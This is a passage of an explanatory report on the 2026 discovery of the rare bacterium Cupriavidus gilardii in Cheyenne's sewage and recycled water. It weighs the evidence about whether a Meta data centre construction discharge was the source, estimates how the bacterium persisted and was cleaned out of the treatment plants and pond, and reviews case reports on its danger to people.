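| Samples with added dirt | Whether soil could have brought it in | Soil varies from place to place, and other bacteria may crowd it out on a dish |

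The reports also omit the volume of each sample, the number of samples in a round and the name of the laboratory. The four rounds, spread over five kinds of water, could have included dozens of discharge samples or only one.

The test method is also missing. A culture dish can reveal only living cells, while a DNA test also detects dead ones. For a species this rare, a careful laboratory would add known *C. gilardii* to a sample of site water and check that its method could find it. Without that check, a negative result may mean only that the method cannot detect this species.

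Meta said in its July statement that the tests "detected no bacteria". That cannot be literally true of samples with added dirt, because a gram of soil usually contains many millions of bacteria. Meta presumably means that the consultant found no *C. gilardii*, which would match its earlier phrase, "no trace of the substance". If no bacteria grew in the consultant's dishes, the method was probably at fault.

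### The joint test

The joint test would be Meta's best evidence if the two sides had split one sample of the original water and sent the halves to different laboratories. A story by the television station Wyoming News Now, republished by Wyoming Public Media, comes close to describing this. According to its summary of the appeal, third-party testing "done at the same time" as the utility's did not detect the bacterium. A negative result from the same tank on 18 March would directly contradict the utility's.

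However, in its statement in the same story, Meta calls the tests "subsequent" and says they took place after its contractor had stopped releasing water. Fortis also says it began its investigation after learning of the problem. The joint test therefore probably took place later, and "at the same time" probably means that both sides sampled together on that later day. Press summaries of the utility's timeline do not mention a joint test, so only Meta's version of the result has been reported.

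### What a negative result can show

Suppose, for illustration, that some water contains an average of one *C. gilardii* cell per 100 millilitres, and that a laboratory tests 100 millilitres of it. One sample may contain three cells and the next none. If the cells are scattered at random, the chance that a sample contains none is e^−n, where n is the average number of cells in a sample of that size and e is about 2.718. Here n is 1, so the laboratory would miss the bacterium about 37% of the time. If it tested four independent samples, it would miss the bacterium in all of them about 2% of the time.

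With a tenth as many cells in the water, n falls to 0.1. A single sample then misses the bacterium 90% of the time, and all four miss it 67% of the time.

By the same formula, four clean samples could at most rule out, with 95% confidence, an average above about 0.75 cells per 100 millilitres. At just under that density, 801,000 gallons of water would still contain more than 20 million cells. Bacteria also break off pipe walls in clumps, which leaves more bottles empty than if the cells were scattered randomly.

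Bad luck in sampling is a poor explanation for Meta's results. Unless the bacterium multiplied after leaving the site, the earlier dilution estimate implies roughly 800 cells in every 100 millilitres of the site's water, and a sound test would almost never miss that many. If the consultant had tested the original water with a method that works for this species, four rounds of negative results would seriously weaken the utility's case.

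The consultant probably did not have the original water, because the water that the utility blames had already gone down the sewer by the time Fortis started testing. Meta calls fill-and-flush a one-time step at this site, so later samples had to come from other pipes or from another stage of the work. Heatmap's summary of Meta's position fairly describes them as "comparable water samples". Fortis's crew may also have emptied, rinsed or disinfected the storage tank by then. A clean sample from May or June is weak evidence about water that left in February. Bottles kept from before 24 March, for example from the test that Mayor Collins said took place before the release, would be stronger evidence, but no report mentions any.

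The less likely a true source would be to test clean, the more the negative tests should lower confidence in the utility's finding. In the earlier illustration, the March sample raised the chance that the site was the source to 91%. If a true source would test clean 90% of the time once the original water had gone, Meta's results lower that chance only to 90%. If bacteria cling to tanks and pipes so well that a true source would test clean only 20% of the time, the chance drops to 67%. The missing test dates and methods would help to decide between these cases.

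### Meta's objections and the utility's answers

Meta's first scientific complaint was about access to data. The utility addressed much of that complaint by releasing records on 20 July, although news reports do not establish whether those records include the laboratory's raw results. The same complaint applies to Meta's side, because news reports describe the consultant's conclusions only through statements by Meta and Fortis and mention no release of the consultant's own reports.

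Meta also asks whether the utility followed proper quality control when it collected and analysed its samples. The closest thing to a published answer came in early July from Erin Lamb, the utility's spokeswoman, who told the *Tribune Eagle* that officials had to verify the source before releasing information and had followed a process "to make sure that everything was done correctly". She did not describe the process. A hundred days passed between the state laboratory's result and the violation notice, ample time for a second sample or a repeat analysis, but press summaries of the timeline do not mention a second positive result from the site.

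The utility has only partly answered whether the sample was representative. It concluded that the bacterium came from the site's outfall while the site was operating under its temporary authorization, according to Wastewater Digest. That links the sample to a permitted discharge, but not to the water from the preceding weeks.

The utility has given no reported answer to Meta's suggestion that contaminated equipment produced the result. WyoFile reported that officials will not answer further questions while the appeal is pending, which means many of Meta's objections will go unanswered in public whether or not the utility has a good reply.

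### Five explanations compared

Growth in the pipes is compatible with arrival in city water or soil, since a few cells could have come in with either and then multiplied while the water stood still. In any of these cases, the utility would be right that the bacterium reached the sewer from the Meta site. The utility would lose its main evidence if the sample was contaminated, and it would have blamed the wrong site if another sewer user was responsible.

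Growth in the pipes or the storage tank fits most of what is known. Water stood on the site before its release, and Collins said that it had tested clean before bacteria grew in it. Copper dissolving from new pipes would help a metal-resistant species by holding back many of its competitors. Kendra Sveum, operations director at Loudoun Water in northern Virginia, told Willson that the utility has found high levels of metals and nutrients in data centre discharges. Such a bacterium would grow well in that mixture.

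The best evidence against growth on the site is the consultant's clean result from stagnant water in uncleaned systems, where one would most expect to find it. Brant's doubt that the bacteria had enough time to grow also counts against it. Meta told Willson that the flush fluid was a "known, monitored" substance without industrial contaminants, but monitoring for chemicals can easily miss bacteria. To settle the question, investigators could scrape slime from the tank, drain valves and dead ends of pipe, and compare any *C. gilardii* with the strain from the treatment plants. Dated cell counts from the tank would be better still, because they would show whether the numbers rose while the water stood there.

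The first cells may have come from the water bought from the city. Treated drinking water is not sterile, and a few hardy bacteria can survive in it. The utility sold the site that water, so it has an obvious interest in rejecting this explanation. Meta would benefit from the explanation, but its own consultant found no *C. gilardii* in the source water, which removes what could have been one of the company's better defences.

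City water is unlikely to have carried many of these cells. The same supply reaches the whole city and returns to the treatment plants every day, so staff would probably have noticed white colonies long before January. The water could still have carried a few cells that multiplied later, and an ordinary sample would miss so few. A decisive test would filter many litres, perhaps hundreds, from the connection that supplied the site.

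Tolman's article does not explain what the firm that Meta calls its water vendor did. If the firm purified or stored the water between the city's meter and the pipes, bacteria could have entered or multiplied in its filters and tanks. The vendor's negative tests count against this, though they have the same gaps in date and method as the consultant's tests.

Soil or dust is at least as plausible an origin, given where the bacterium normally lives. But groundwater also seeps into city sewers through cracks, and other building sites produce mud, so if local soil alone could cause such an episode, Cheyenne would probably have had one before. Soil therefore explains the bacterium's appearance in 2026 only if the bacterium also grew in standing water.

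The consultant's samples with added dirt apparently addressed this possibility and were negative. These results would be more convincing if the dirt came from several parts of the site, including the yard where the crew stored pipe, but the reports omit its origin. Investigators could repeat the test with many soil samples and a growth medium containing enough copper to suppress most other bacteria. Finding the plants' strain in the soil would be strong evidence, while a different strain of *C. gilardii* would only confirm that the species lives there.

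Contamination of the utility's sample would explain why every later test was clean. A few drops of effluent on a glove or a reused sampler could have reached the bottle. The state laboratory's involvement only partly guards against this, because WyoFile's account does not make clear whether that laboratory received its own water sample from the site or colonies that the utility had already grown. If it received colonies, its result would carry over any mistake made in the utility's laboratory.

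Contamination cannot explain the bacterium's presence in both treatment plants before anyone sampled the site. Some other source would still have to account for that. In the objections that the press has reported, Meta asks whether the utility considered the possibility of a mistake but offers no evidence of one.

A genetic match between the site and the plants would not help here, because a bottle contaminated with effluent would contain the plants' strain, as would a bottle from the true source. If the utility has a clean field blank from 18 March, Meta's suggestion is much weaker. The number of colonies on the original dish would also help. Stray drops would probably leave only a few, so hundreds would suggest that the water itself was the source.

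Another user of the sewers could have released the bacterium, and the utility's reported search does not rule this out. A second source would also help to explain why the bacterium appeared at both treatment plants. The utility associates *C. gilardii* with some industrial metal processes and advanced manufacturing, so a metalworking business is a conceivable source. Another building site is also conceivable, since Cheyenne LEADS counted five data centre projects under construction in and around the city, including Meta's, according to Heatmap. The utility knew of no other fill-and-flush discharges, but it does not always know what enters its sewers. Officials told Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine that Cheyenne's plants have received petrol, grease and concrete over the past two decades.

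The positive sample from the site is evidence against this. So is the utility's failure to detect the bacterium in treated effluent by late June, three months after the Meta site stopped discharging. A business that was still releasing it would probably have contaminated the plants again. But the utility had been disinfecting and flushing in the meantime, so the timing alone can't show that the Meta site was the source, and a different user might have released the bacterium only once.

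Samples from other industrial users and from sewer branches above and below the Meta site would be the most direct test, provided that the utility took them before the clean-up. It later flushed the sewer mains, which probably washed away much of the bacterial evidence. Its records of who was discharging between January and March should still exist and could at least identify any other company that started and stopped at about the same time as Fortis.

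## How the bacterium spread through the recycled water system and was removed

Whoever released *C. gilardii*, it was in the effluent of both Cheyenne treatment plants by mid-January. From there it reached the recycled water network, a storage pond and two creeks. It was still causing problems weeks after Fortis stopped discharging on 24 March, although water passes through a typical sewage plant in about a day. The most likely reason is that some of the bacteria had settled among the microbes that clean the sewage.

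### How a stray bacterium settles in a sewage plant

In the most common sewage treatment design, called activated sludge, heavy solids first sink in a settling tank. The remaining liquid flows into a second tank, where operators bubble air through it. Bacteria feed on the dissolved waste and stick together in clumps called flocs. In a third tank, the flocs sink and the cleared water runs off the top. Pumps return most of the flocs to the second tank, and operators discard the rest.

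Water may therefore spend only about eight hours in the air tank, while a floc stays in the plant for perhaps five to twenty days, a period engineers call the sludge age. A bacterium that sticks to a floc has days to multiply, whereas one floating freely soon leaves with the water.

*C. gilardii* needs oxygen and can feed on simple organic compounds, so it might grow in an air tank. But it would have to compete with billions of bacteria better adapted to sewage, and single-celled predators would eat some of it. It can persist only if it multiplies at least as fast as the operators discard it. With a sludge age of ten days, they discard about a tenth of the flocs each day, so the bacterium must double roughly once a week to keep up (10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9 days).

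The table applies this to the 90 days after the last new cells arrive. The figures are illustrative because Cheyenne's sludge age is not public.

| Time the newcomer takes to double | Share left after 90 days, at a sludge age of ten days |
|---|---|
| It does not grow | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 14 days | About 1% |
| 7 days | About 92% |
| 5 days | More than at the start, until food or space runs out |

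City officials said the bacterium had become established in biological treatment at both plants, according to Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *U.S. data centre construction discharge linked to rare bacterium*. The bacterium's persistence after March supports this, though slime in the sewers could also have kept supplying new cells. If "established" means the bacterium was growing as fast as the operators discarded it, waiting would not have been enough to get rid of it.

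Before the water leaves a plant, disinfection kills most of the bacteria that did not settle. According to Kwan and Bassett, Cheyenne's irrigation water also gets tertiary treatment, a further stage that usually includes filters. Cells can survive either step if a scrap of floc shields them. If 10,000 cells remained in every 100 millilitres and the two steps together removed 99.9% of them, ten would still get through, enough to produce visible colonies on a dish.

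Strong told the *Wyoming Tribune Eagle*, in the report that Recently Heard reposted, that treatment could not remove the bacterium from all the waste water. The plants may still have been working properly. *C. gilardii* is not a regulated contaminant, and the routine test is for gut bacteria, so the water could have met its usual standard even with *C. gilardii* in it.

### Into the pond, the irrigation pipes and the creeks

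Cheyenne can irrigate with treated sewage because it upgraded its treatment plants with money from the Clean Water State Revolving Fund, a public loan programme, according to Wastewater Digest's *City of Cheyenne Receives EPA Award for Upgrade to Water Treatment Process*. The recycled water system includes Prairie View Pond. EPA, the federal environment agency, counts storage ponds as part of landscape irrigation in its summary of Wyoming's reuse rules.

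Contamination is harder to remove when the system includes a pond, because disinfectant loses strength in open water and bacteria can shelter in mud and among algae. Cleaning the pond achieves little if a contaminated plant keeps sending effluent into it.

The bacterium entered the recycled water system before the utility identified a source, according to Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine, so it was there by 24 March. The magazine also reports that the utility took the system offline soon after its seasonal start and then cleaned it for two months. The system restarted on 29 June, which puts the shutdown at around the end of April. By then, contaminated water had been somewhere in the system for at least a month, perhaps in the pond or in pipes that the utility was filling for the season.

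It is less clear how much of this water the sprinklers sprayed. Strong said the utility chose not to run the system until tests showed the bacterium was gone, which could mean that irrigation never began. WyoFile reported that the city had to stop irrigating sports fields and parks, which implies that irrigation had begun. A short period of filling pipes and testing sprinklers would fit both accounts. In that case, some contaminated water probably reached the grass, but for a much shorter time than the bacterium was in the treatment plants.

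The utility started the system even though it had known since 23 February that the bacterium was in its effluent. Public accounts do not give its reasoning, but it may have expected the treatment plants to clear themselves once the discharges stopped. That would have been reasonable if the bacterium was not growing, because at a sludge age of ten days, about 95% of it would have gone within a month. Waiting for a clean test before the seasonal start would still have been safer.

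According to the utility's timeline, quoted by WyoFile, the bacterium passed into both Crow Creek and Dry Creek. In early July, Strong had mentioned only Crow Creek. The timeline is the better source because the utility compiled it later, from its records.

The utility could not shut the treatment plants because sewage arrives every day. Closing the recycled water system probably sent more effluent into the creeks, since the water could no longer be used for irrigation. No account mentions an attempt to disinfect the creeks. Doing so would have made little sense, because enough chlorine to kill the bacterium could also kill fish, and the current would carry the cells away anyway.

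### Flushing and disinfection

Watson (2026), in *Cowboy State Daily Video Newscast*, said the clean-up took months. The two months given in most other accounts cover the recycled water system, but the timeline also includes flushing the sewer mains and changing how the treatment plants ran. Press summaries give no dates for these two jobs.

Flushing the sewers early would have made sense, because flushing sends slime from the pipe walls down to the treatment plants. If crews had cleaned the plants before flushing, the slime might have contaminated them again.

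Operators cannot disinfect the biological stage of a plant as they would a pipe, because the chlorine would also kill the bacteria that treat the sewage. They can discard sludge faster. If they cut the sludge age from ten days to five, a bacterium must double at least every three and a half days to survive there. This limits how much they can shorten the sludge age, because some of the useful bacteria also grow slowly, particularly those that break down ammonia. Operators can also disinfect the finished water more strongly. The utility recorded an "alteration of operation" at the plants, which could describe either measure.

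Wastewater Digest's *Cheyenne traces wastewater contamination to data center construction discharge* reported in July that crews had drained and disinfected the whole recycled water network and Prairie View Pond. According to WyoFile, the city used drinking water for some of the cleaning. Dead ends and the small pipes that feed sprinklers are difficult to disinfect in a network like this because water barely moves there. American utilities commonly disinfect a new drinking water main by filling it with water containing 25 milligrams of chlorine per litre and leaving it for a day. Irrigation pipes that have carried treated sewage for years contain more slime and may need longer or repeated treatment.

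The utility treated the pond with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach. Wastewater Digest reports that it did so several times. WyoFile lists both chlorine and sodium hypochlorite, which may be two products or two names for the same treatment.

The published accounts do not give the dose, but the quantities are easy to estimate. WyoFile mentions a pond of 3 million gallons, probably Prairie View. A gallon of water weighs 8.34 pounds, and one milligram per litre is about one part per million by weight. The amount of chlorine in pounds is therefore:

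millions of gallons × milligrams per litre × 8.34

Bringing the full pond to 10 milligrams per litre, for example, would take about 250 pounds of chlorine (3 × 10 × 8.34). Industrial sodium hypochlorite at 12.5%, a common strength, contains roughly a pound of usable chlorine per gallon, so crews would need about 240 gallons.

Much of that dose might never reach the bacteria. Treated sewage can contain ammonia, and each milligram of ammonia nitrogen uses up about eight to ten milligrams of chlorine before any free chlorine is left. Algae and mud consume more, and sunlight breaks down what remains. Draining the pond first would help, because it would leave less water to treat and let crews reach the mud. Even so, several rounds of treatment are unsurprising and don't suggest that the bacterium was unusually resistant to chlorine.

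### Replacement water and the size of the bill

Press accounts of the records do not give the volume or cost of the drinking water that the utility used for irrigation while the system was offline. The utility cited "significant labor hours and expense", and WyoFile described the work as expensive, but neither gave figures. The $10,000 that Meta paid was a fine and does not indicate how much the clean-up cost.

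An inch of water over one acre is about 27,150 gallons, so watering 100 acres an inch deep each week for nine weeks would take roughly 24 million gallons. That is about 30 times the 801,000 gallons that the site reportedly discharged. The actual area and the spring rainfall could change this estimate a great deal. Some of the drinking water would have been used anyway, because the recycled supply normally contains some.

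In the late 1990s Cheyenne switched a park and three 18-hole golf courses from treated to untreated water. This saved 3 million gallons of treated water on a peak summer day, according to the Wyoming Water Development Commission, a state body that helped pay for the work. That is nearly four times the total discharge from the Meta site. The 2026 shutdown ended before July, usually the hottest month, so the utility avoided the most expensive weeks.

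Chemicals were probably a small part of the bill. At an assumed $3 a gallon, the hypochlorite for one dose of the pond would cost about $720. At an assumed $5 per thousand gallons, 24 million gallons of drinking water would sell for about $120,000, though the utility's cost of producing it would be lower. Wages and laboratory work would add to the total. These figures are rough guesses, and only the utility's accounts could support a claim for repayment, which Meta is already resisting in its appeal.

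### Clear tests and the restart

In late June, follow-up tests detected no *C. gilardii* in the treated effluent, and the utility restarted the recycled water system on 29 June. Wastewater Digest reports that the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality cleared the restart. Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine instead mentions consultation with the Laramie County Public Health Department. Both probably happened, since the state agency regulates the use of treated sewage and the county department advises on health. The utility had told the state agency about the bacterium as soon as it confirmed the species.

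The state laboratory had taken 6 and 11 days to identify the earlier samples. If the utility used the same laboratory again, the clear results in late June were for water sampled a week or more earlier. The utility therefore needed to keep sampling after the restart, and it said it would.

Reports differ on whether the bacterium was completely removed. Strong said in early July that both plants had tested negative, and Tolman reported two weeks later that officials had found no remaining bacteria at either one. Meta says in its appeal that any contamination has been "fully remediated". But according to Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine, the utility also said that minimal traces remained in its treatment facilities.

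The simplest explanation for the apparent conflict is that these statements concern different parts of the plants. Tolman's wording covers the plants as a whole, but Wastewater Digest specifies treated effluent, the water that mattered for the restart. Treated effluent can test clean while a few cells survive in the sludge, because settling, filtration and disinfection come in between. The samples may also come from different dates.

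The utility's admission that traces remained is more believable than a claim of complete removal, because the utility had little to gain from it while asking residents to accept recycled water on their parks again. Small numbers of the bacterium in the sludge would not make the restart a mistake as long as the irrigation water stayed clear, but they could multiply if conditions in the tanks changed. Regular tests of the sludge and the pond mud would detect such growth earlier than tests of the effluent alone.

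## What medical studies show about the bacterium's danger

Doctors have published few reports of people infected with *C. gilardii*, and most of those patients were old or already seriously ill. Press coverage of Cheyenne often mentions a death rate above 30%. That figure comes from a medical review of the wider group of bacteria that includes *C. gilardii*, and it is a poor guide to the risk of breathing in irrigation spray.

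### Habitat, names and identification

*C. gilardii* is one of several species in the genus *Cupriavidus*. It has been found in untreated drinking water, city ponds, farm soil, plants, and soil containing heavy metals or natural asphalt, according to *Comparative Genomics Reveals a Well-Conserved Intrinsic Resistome in the Emerging Multidrug-Resistant Pathogen* (Ruiz, McCarley and colleagues, 2019). The two strains described in *Physiology, Heavy Metal Resistance, and Genome Analysis of Two Cupriavidus gilardii Strains* (González-Sánchez, Lozano-Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) came from a Mexican mine. *Cupriavidus* bacteria grow best at 37 to 40 °C, according to *Clinical Management of Severe Cupriavidus gilardii Superinfection After Influenza a Virus Pneumonia* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), so the human body is warm enough for them.

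The species has had three names. Microbiologists first described it in 1999 as *Ralstonia gilardii*. In 2004 one team moved it to a new genus, *Wautersia*, and later that year another team showed that *Wautersia* was the same as *Cupriavidus*, a genus named in 1987. Qin, Dong and Qin (2026) recount this history in *Two cases of Cupriavidus gilardii infection presenting as pneumonia and cholecystitis*. A search under the current name can miss older reports, which makes infections harder to count. For example, a 2001 report on a seven-year-old girl with leukaemia used the name *Ralstonia gilardii*.

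Misidentification hides other cases. Hospital laboratories often rely on panels of biochemical tests, many of which are negative for *C. gilardii*. *First case report of infection due to Cupriavidus gilardii* (Kobayashi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2016) describes a patient in Tokyo whose bacteria two commercial systems failed to identify. The team had to sequence the 16S gene, which matched the reference strain at 1,408 of 1,411 letters. Mass spectrometry has since made identification easier. Qin's hospital in China used it to identify *C. gilardii* in two patients, with a stated confidence of 99.9%.

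### Resistance to metals and antibiotics

Bacteria can survive high levels of a metal by pumping it out of the cell before it becomes poisonous. *Genome Sequence Analysis of the Naphthenic Acid Degrading and Metal Resistant Bacterium* (2015) lists genes in one *C. gilardii* strain for resistance to copper, zinc, cadmium, cobalt, nickel, lead, mercury, silver and chromate. A strain with these genes may resist the metals, but growth tests are needed to measure how much of each it tolerates. Metal resistance would not in itself make the bacterium more dangerous to people.

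Antibiotic resistance matters more to a patient. *C. gilardii* appears to have a pump that expels meropenem, a carbapenem antibiotic of the kind hospitals often reserve for severe infections. It also makes one enzyme that may weaken gentamicin and tobramycin and another that acts against ampicillin. This resistance comes from the bacterium's own genes, so a soil strain can have it without exposure to a hospital. Qin and colleagues report that most strains remain sensitive to several other drugs, including minocycline, cefepime and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

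"Resistant" is a less exact term for *C. gilardii* than for common bacteria. To test for resistance, a laboratory measures the lowest concentration of a drug that stops growth and compares it with an agreed threshold. The American standards body for these tests has not set definitive thresholds for *C. gilardii*, so Kobayashi and colleagues used those for another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

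Some strains also resist colistin, a last-resort antibiotic. In *MCR-5-Producing Colistin-Resistant Cupriavidus gilardii Strain from Well Water in Batna, Algeria*, Cherak, Loucif and colleagues (2021) found one such strain in a well. It carried *mcr-5*, a resistance gene that can move between species. According to Qin and colleagues, researchers have often found this gene in hospital water and sewage. No news account mentions testing the Cheyenne strain for the gene or for resistance to any antibiotic. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Data Centre Contractor Triggers Biohazard Scare After Flushing Rare Bacterium* described the bacterium in the sewers as multidrug-resistant, but that description refers to the species.

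Antibiotic resistance makes an infection harder to treat, but it doesn't make it easier to catch. The main danger is that a doctor starts with a drug that doesn't work. *Challenge of Cupriavidus gilardii infection in an immunocompromised child* urges doctors to consider this bacterium when a child with a weak immune system has sepsis that does not respond to carbapenems.

### The review behind the 31%

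The figure comes from the March 2026 article in *Infectious Disease Reports* by Guo and colleagues, who combined a report on their own patient with a review of earlier cases. IBTimes UK and Dagens' *Potentially deadly bacterium found at Meta's AI data center project* both wrongly attributed the figure to the *International Journal of Infectious Diseases*.

Guo's team searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for "*Cupriavidus* infection" from the start of 2009 to 1 April 2025. They accepted case reports and small series in any language if the clinical details were complete. They found 110 articles, of which 24 qualified, describing 31 patients. Including the team's own patient, 10 of 32 died. The count excludes the girl with leukaemia, who fell ill before 2009.

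Most of the 32 patients were already very sick. Eighteen had undergone a procedure that put a tube or device into a blood vessel, 11 had heart or circulatory disease, seven had conditions present from birth, and six had blood diseases such as leukaemia. Some were in more than one of these groups.

Doctors found the bacteria in the blood or on a catheter in 24 patients, in the airways or lungs in seven, and in skin or soft tissue in four. A positive blood test does not show how the bacteria entered the body, although the review describes these sites as routes of infection. For many of these patients the catheter was probably the source, because bacteria on its surface can pass directly into the blood.

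Doctors usually treated the infections with antibiotics, often cefepime, ciprofloxacin, piperacillin-tazobactam or meropenem. They also removed some infected catheters and implants, and drained an abscess. Twenty-two patients recovered, including one who received no treatment.

The review covers the whole genus, and its table lists only eight of the 32 patients as having *C. gilardii*. IBTimes UK wrongly linked all ten deaths, "including several immunocompromised children", to *C. gilardii*, the species found in Cheyenne. Three of the ten were children, but two of them had a different species, *C. pauculus*.

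Correcting the error does not make *C. gilardii* look milder. Five of the eight patients with it died, compared with four of the 18 who had *C. pauculus*. The review's text calls *C. pauculus* the deadliest species, but its table contradicts this. One of the eight *C. gilardii* patients, a 26-year-old woman with leukaemia, probably does not belong in that group either, because the original report on her case announced a new species. Without her, four of the seven patients died.

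Qin and colleagues' list is better for Cheyenne because it covers only *C. gilardii* and goes back to 2001. Five of its 13 patients died. The 95% intervals below show how much each share could vary by chance alone if the patients were a random sample of all infections.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Share who died | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genus (Guo and colleagues) | 32 | 10 | 31% | 18% to 49% |
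| *C. pauculus* (Guo and colleagues) | 18 | 4 | 22% | 9% to 45% |
| *C. gilardii* (Guo and colleagues) | 8 | 5 | 63% | 31% to 86% |
| *C. gilardii* (Qin and colleagues) | 13 | 5 | 38% | 18% to 64% |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Eight of the 32 patients in the first row come from two reports of four patients each, and one of those reports describes spread within a hospital. Patients who share a ward and its equipment provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients.

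### What happened to individual patients

The only child on Qin's list who died was a 12-year-old girl, whose case Karafin and colleagues published in 2010. She had aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells, including those that fight infection. She developed fever and abdominal pain, and doctors found *C. gilardii* in her throat, stool and blood. She received five antibiotics. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, the bacterium became resistant to two of them, cefepime and ciprofloxacin, during treatment. The stool result suggests that she carried the bacterium in her gut. Gut bacteria can enter the blood of someone with so few infection-fighting cells.

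Guo and colleagues' own patient was a man of about 70 with diabetes who had caught influenza a month before he entered hospital. He needed a breathing tube and catheters, and received steroids, which weaken the immune system. Two genetic tests of fluid from his lungs did not detect *C. gilardii*. It appeared in his blood more than three weeks after admission, so he may well have acquired it in the hospital. By then he had taken meropenem, to which his strain was resistant. His doctors switched him to drugs including levofloxacin, which worked against the strain in the laboratory, but he died of septic shock and organ failure. His lungs were already so badly damaged that it is hard to know how much the bacterium contributed to his death. Guo's team notes that deaths in *Cupriavidus* infections usually result from other illnesses or complications.

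The Tokyo patient, who survived, was 90 and had received a replacement pacemaker a month earlier. Pus came from the surgical wound, and tests found the bacterium there, in her blood and on the pacemaker's wire. Her fever eased only after surgeons cut away part of the wire. The strain became resistant to ciprofloxacin during treatment, so doctors changed drugs, and she went home on day 41. They suspected the bacterium had entered through the surgical wound. She had no known contact with soil or plants.

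Kobayashi's team presented this case as the first infection in a patient without obvious immune deficiency. *Severe pneumonia due to Cupriavidus gilardii in a critically ill patient* (2026) cites it and a Chinese case as evidence that doctors may have substantially underestimated the bacterium. The argument has some force, since *C. gilardii* can evidently infect people whose immune systems have not collapsed. But the Chinese patient was 87 and had chronic lung disease, so neither case suggests much danger to a healthy adult.

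Nine of the 13 patients on Qin's list were 68 or older. The list gives no underlying illness for two of the older men, but that may only mean that nobody recorded one. None of the four younger patients was healthy. They were a man of 50 taking drugs that suppress immunity, a kidney transplant patient of 36, and the two girls with blood diseases.

### Why 31% is not the risk to an exposed person

The risk that matters to someone in a park has two parts:

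risk of death after exposure = chance of infection × chance that the infection is fatal

The published death rates concern only the second part, and probably exaggerate it. Doctors take blood samples from people who are very ill, and journals publish rare or dramatic cases. Someone with a mild infection may recover before any laboratory looks for the cause. If nine people had recovered unnoticed for every patient in the review, the death rate would be 10 in 320, or about 3%. Misidentification could also hide deaths, but mild cases are much easier to miss.

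The chance of infection is unknown because nobody counts the people who are exposed to the bacterium and stay well. There are probably a great many, since it lives in soil, ponds and wells on several continents. Qin's list contains 13 patients in 25 years. Even if doctors missed 99 of every 100 infections, there would have been 1,300 cases worldwide in that time, or about one a week.

If one in 100,000 exposed people became infected and 31% of those infected died, an exposed person's risk of death would be about one in 320,000. This estimate depends almost entirely on the infection rate, which is invented.

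This reasoning is weaker for Cheyenne because sprinklers supplied with contaminated water would expose people in a less familiar way. Ordinary contact with soil or pond water may involve very few cells, or cells that never reach the lungs.

### Irrigation spray and creek water

Milman reported that city officials worried residents might inhale evaporating droplets. Most water from a sprinkler falls quickly as large drops, but a small part becomes fine mist. The mist's droplets can evaporate until they are small enough to drift and reach deep into the lungs. *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, spreads this way. It too lives naturally in water and seldom harms people who drink that water.

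There is no comparable evidence for *C. gilardii*. Neither Guo nor Qin lists an infection that doctors traced to airborne droplets, from sprinklers or any other source. Five of Qin's 13 patients had the bacterium in their sputum or lung fluid, but it could have been inhaled with food or saliva, or entered through a breathing tube. One of the five, who recovered, was a 72-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and diabetes who had not recently been in hospital. Parkinson's disease impairs swallowing, and her doctors could not rule out that she had breathed in small amounts of the bacterium from her own mouth and throat.

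The dose from a sprinkler might have been tiny. If the irrigation water held ten cells per 100 millilitres and a passer-by inhaled a hundredth of a millilitre as mist, only about one passer-by in a thousand would inhale a single cell. At 10,000 cells per 100 millilitres, each would inhale about one. Nobody knows how many cells it takes to cause an infection, but the number is probably far lower for a transplant patient than for a healthy person. According to EPA's summary, Wyoming's reuse rules distinguish irrigated land with high, moderate and low potential for public exposure, so a busy sports field and a fenced verge would be quite different cases, even with the same water.

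Frank Strong of the utility considered the creeks a low risk because the bacterium occurs naturally and because people are not generally exposed to creek water as they are to spray. The first reason is weak, because it applies equally to the irrigation water. The second is better, since far more people walk through parks than wade in Crow Creek, and droplets can carry bacteria directly to the lungs.

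The few people who do go into the creek could get a larger dose. A child who swallows ten millilitres takes in a thousand times as much water as the passer-by in the example above. Stomach acid would kill many of the bacteria, and the creek water would dilute the effluent. A healthy child would probably be fine. But someone with very few white blood cells, like the girl with aplastic anaemia, would have good reason to stay out, as would anyone with weak immunity and an open wound.

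News coverage mentions no illness in Cheyenne linked to the bacterium, but it also quotes no official saying that there was none or that hospitals looked for cases. A large outbreak of severe pneumonia would probably have attracted attention, but one or two infections might have gone unnoticed, especially among elderly patients with other illnesses, because a laboratory could easily fail to identify the species.

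### "Low risk" and the decision to shut the system

In answers it published in July, which WyoFile quoted, the utility called the incident a "low risk to public health" and used this judgement to explain why it had not told the public sooner. Yet it had shut down the recycled water system for about two months, which at first sight seems hard to justify for a low risk.

Calling the risk "low" is consistent with the shutdown if "low" was the utility's best guess and the shutdown reflected how uncertain that guess was. Suppose that 2,000 of the roughly 75,000 people the utility serves have seriously weakened immunity and spend time near the sprinklers. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of infection, the expected number of infections would be 0.002, which is negligible. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected number would be 0.2, and the city would have nearly a one-in-five chance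 of at least one serious infection. Both figures mean a low risk for any one person, and there is too little medical research to tell which is more accurate. The utility could remove the risk from spray by switching to drinking water, which was expensive but available.

Strong gave a similar explanation in a *Wyoming Tribune Eagle* article that Recently Heard reposted. He described the shutdown as a cautious response to a bacterium about which there was little information, and mentioned internet searches that suggested a danger to people with weak immune systems. This is a sensible basis for turning off sprinklers, but a weaker one for assuring a whole city that the risk was low. The case reports do broadly support the utility's conclusion for healthy people.

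Shutting off the sprinklers helped lower the risk, so the timing of the utility's judgement matters. Public accounts do not establish whether it came before or after the shutoff. They also omit the advice of the county public health department, which the utility consulted before the restart.

The utility's press release of 26 June, quoted in WaterTechOnline's *Cheyenne Suspends Industrial Wastewater Discharge Amid Bacterium Discovery at Meta Data Facility*, was more specific. It described infections as extremely rare but warned of possible risks to "immunocompromised individuals and the elderly through direct exposure". This warning matches the published cases better than a single rating for the whole public. An 85-year-old golfer with lung disease and a healthy teenager on a football pitch might breathe the same spray, but only the golfer resembles patients on Qin's list.

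## The violation notice, the law behind it and Meta's appeal

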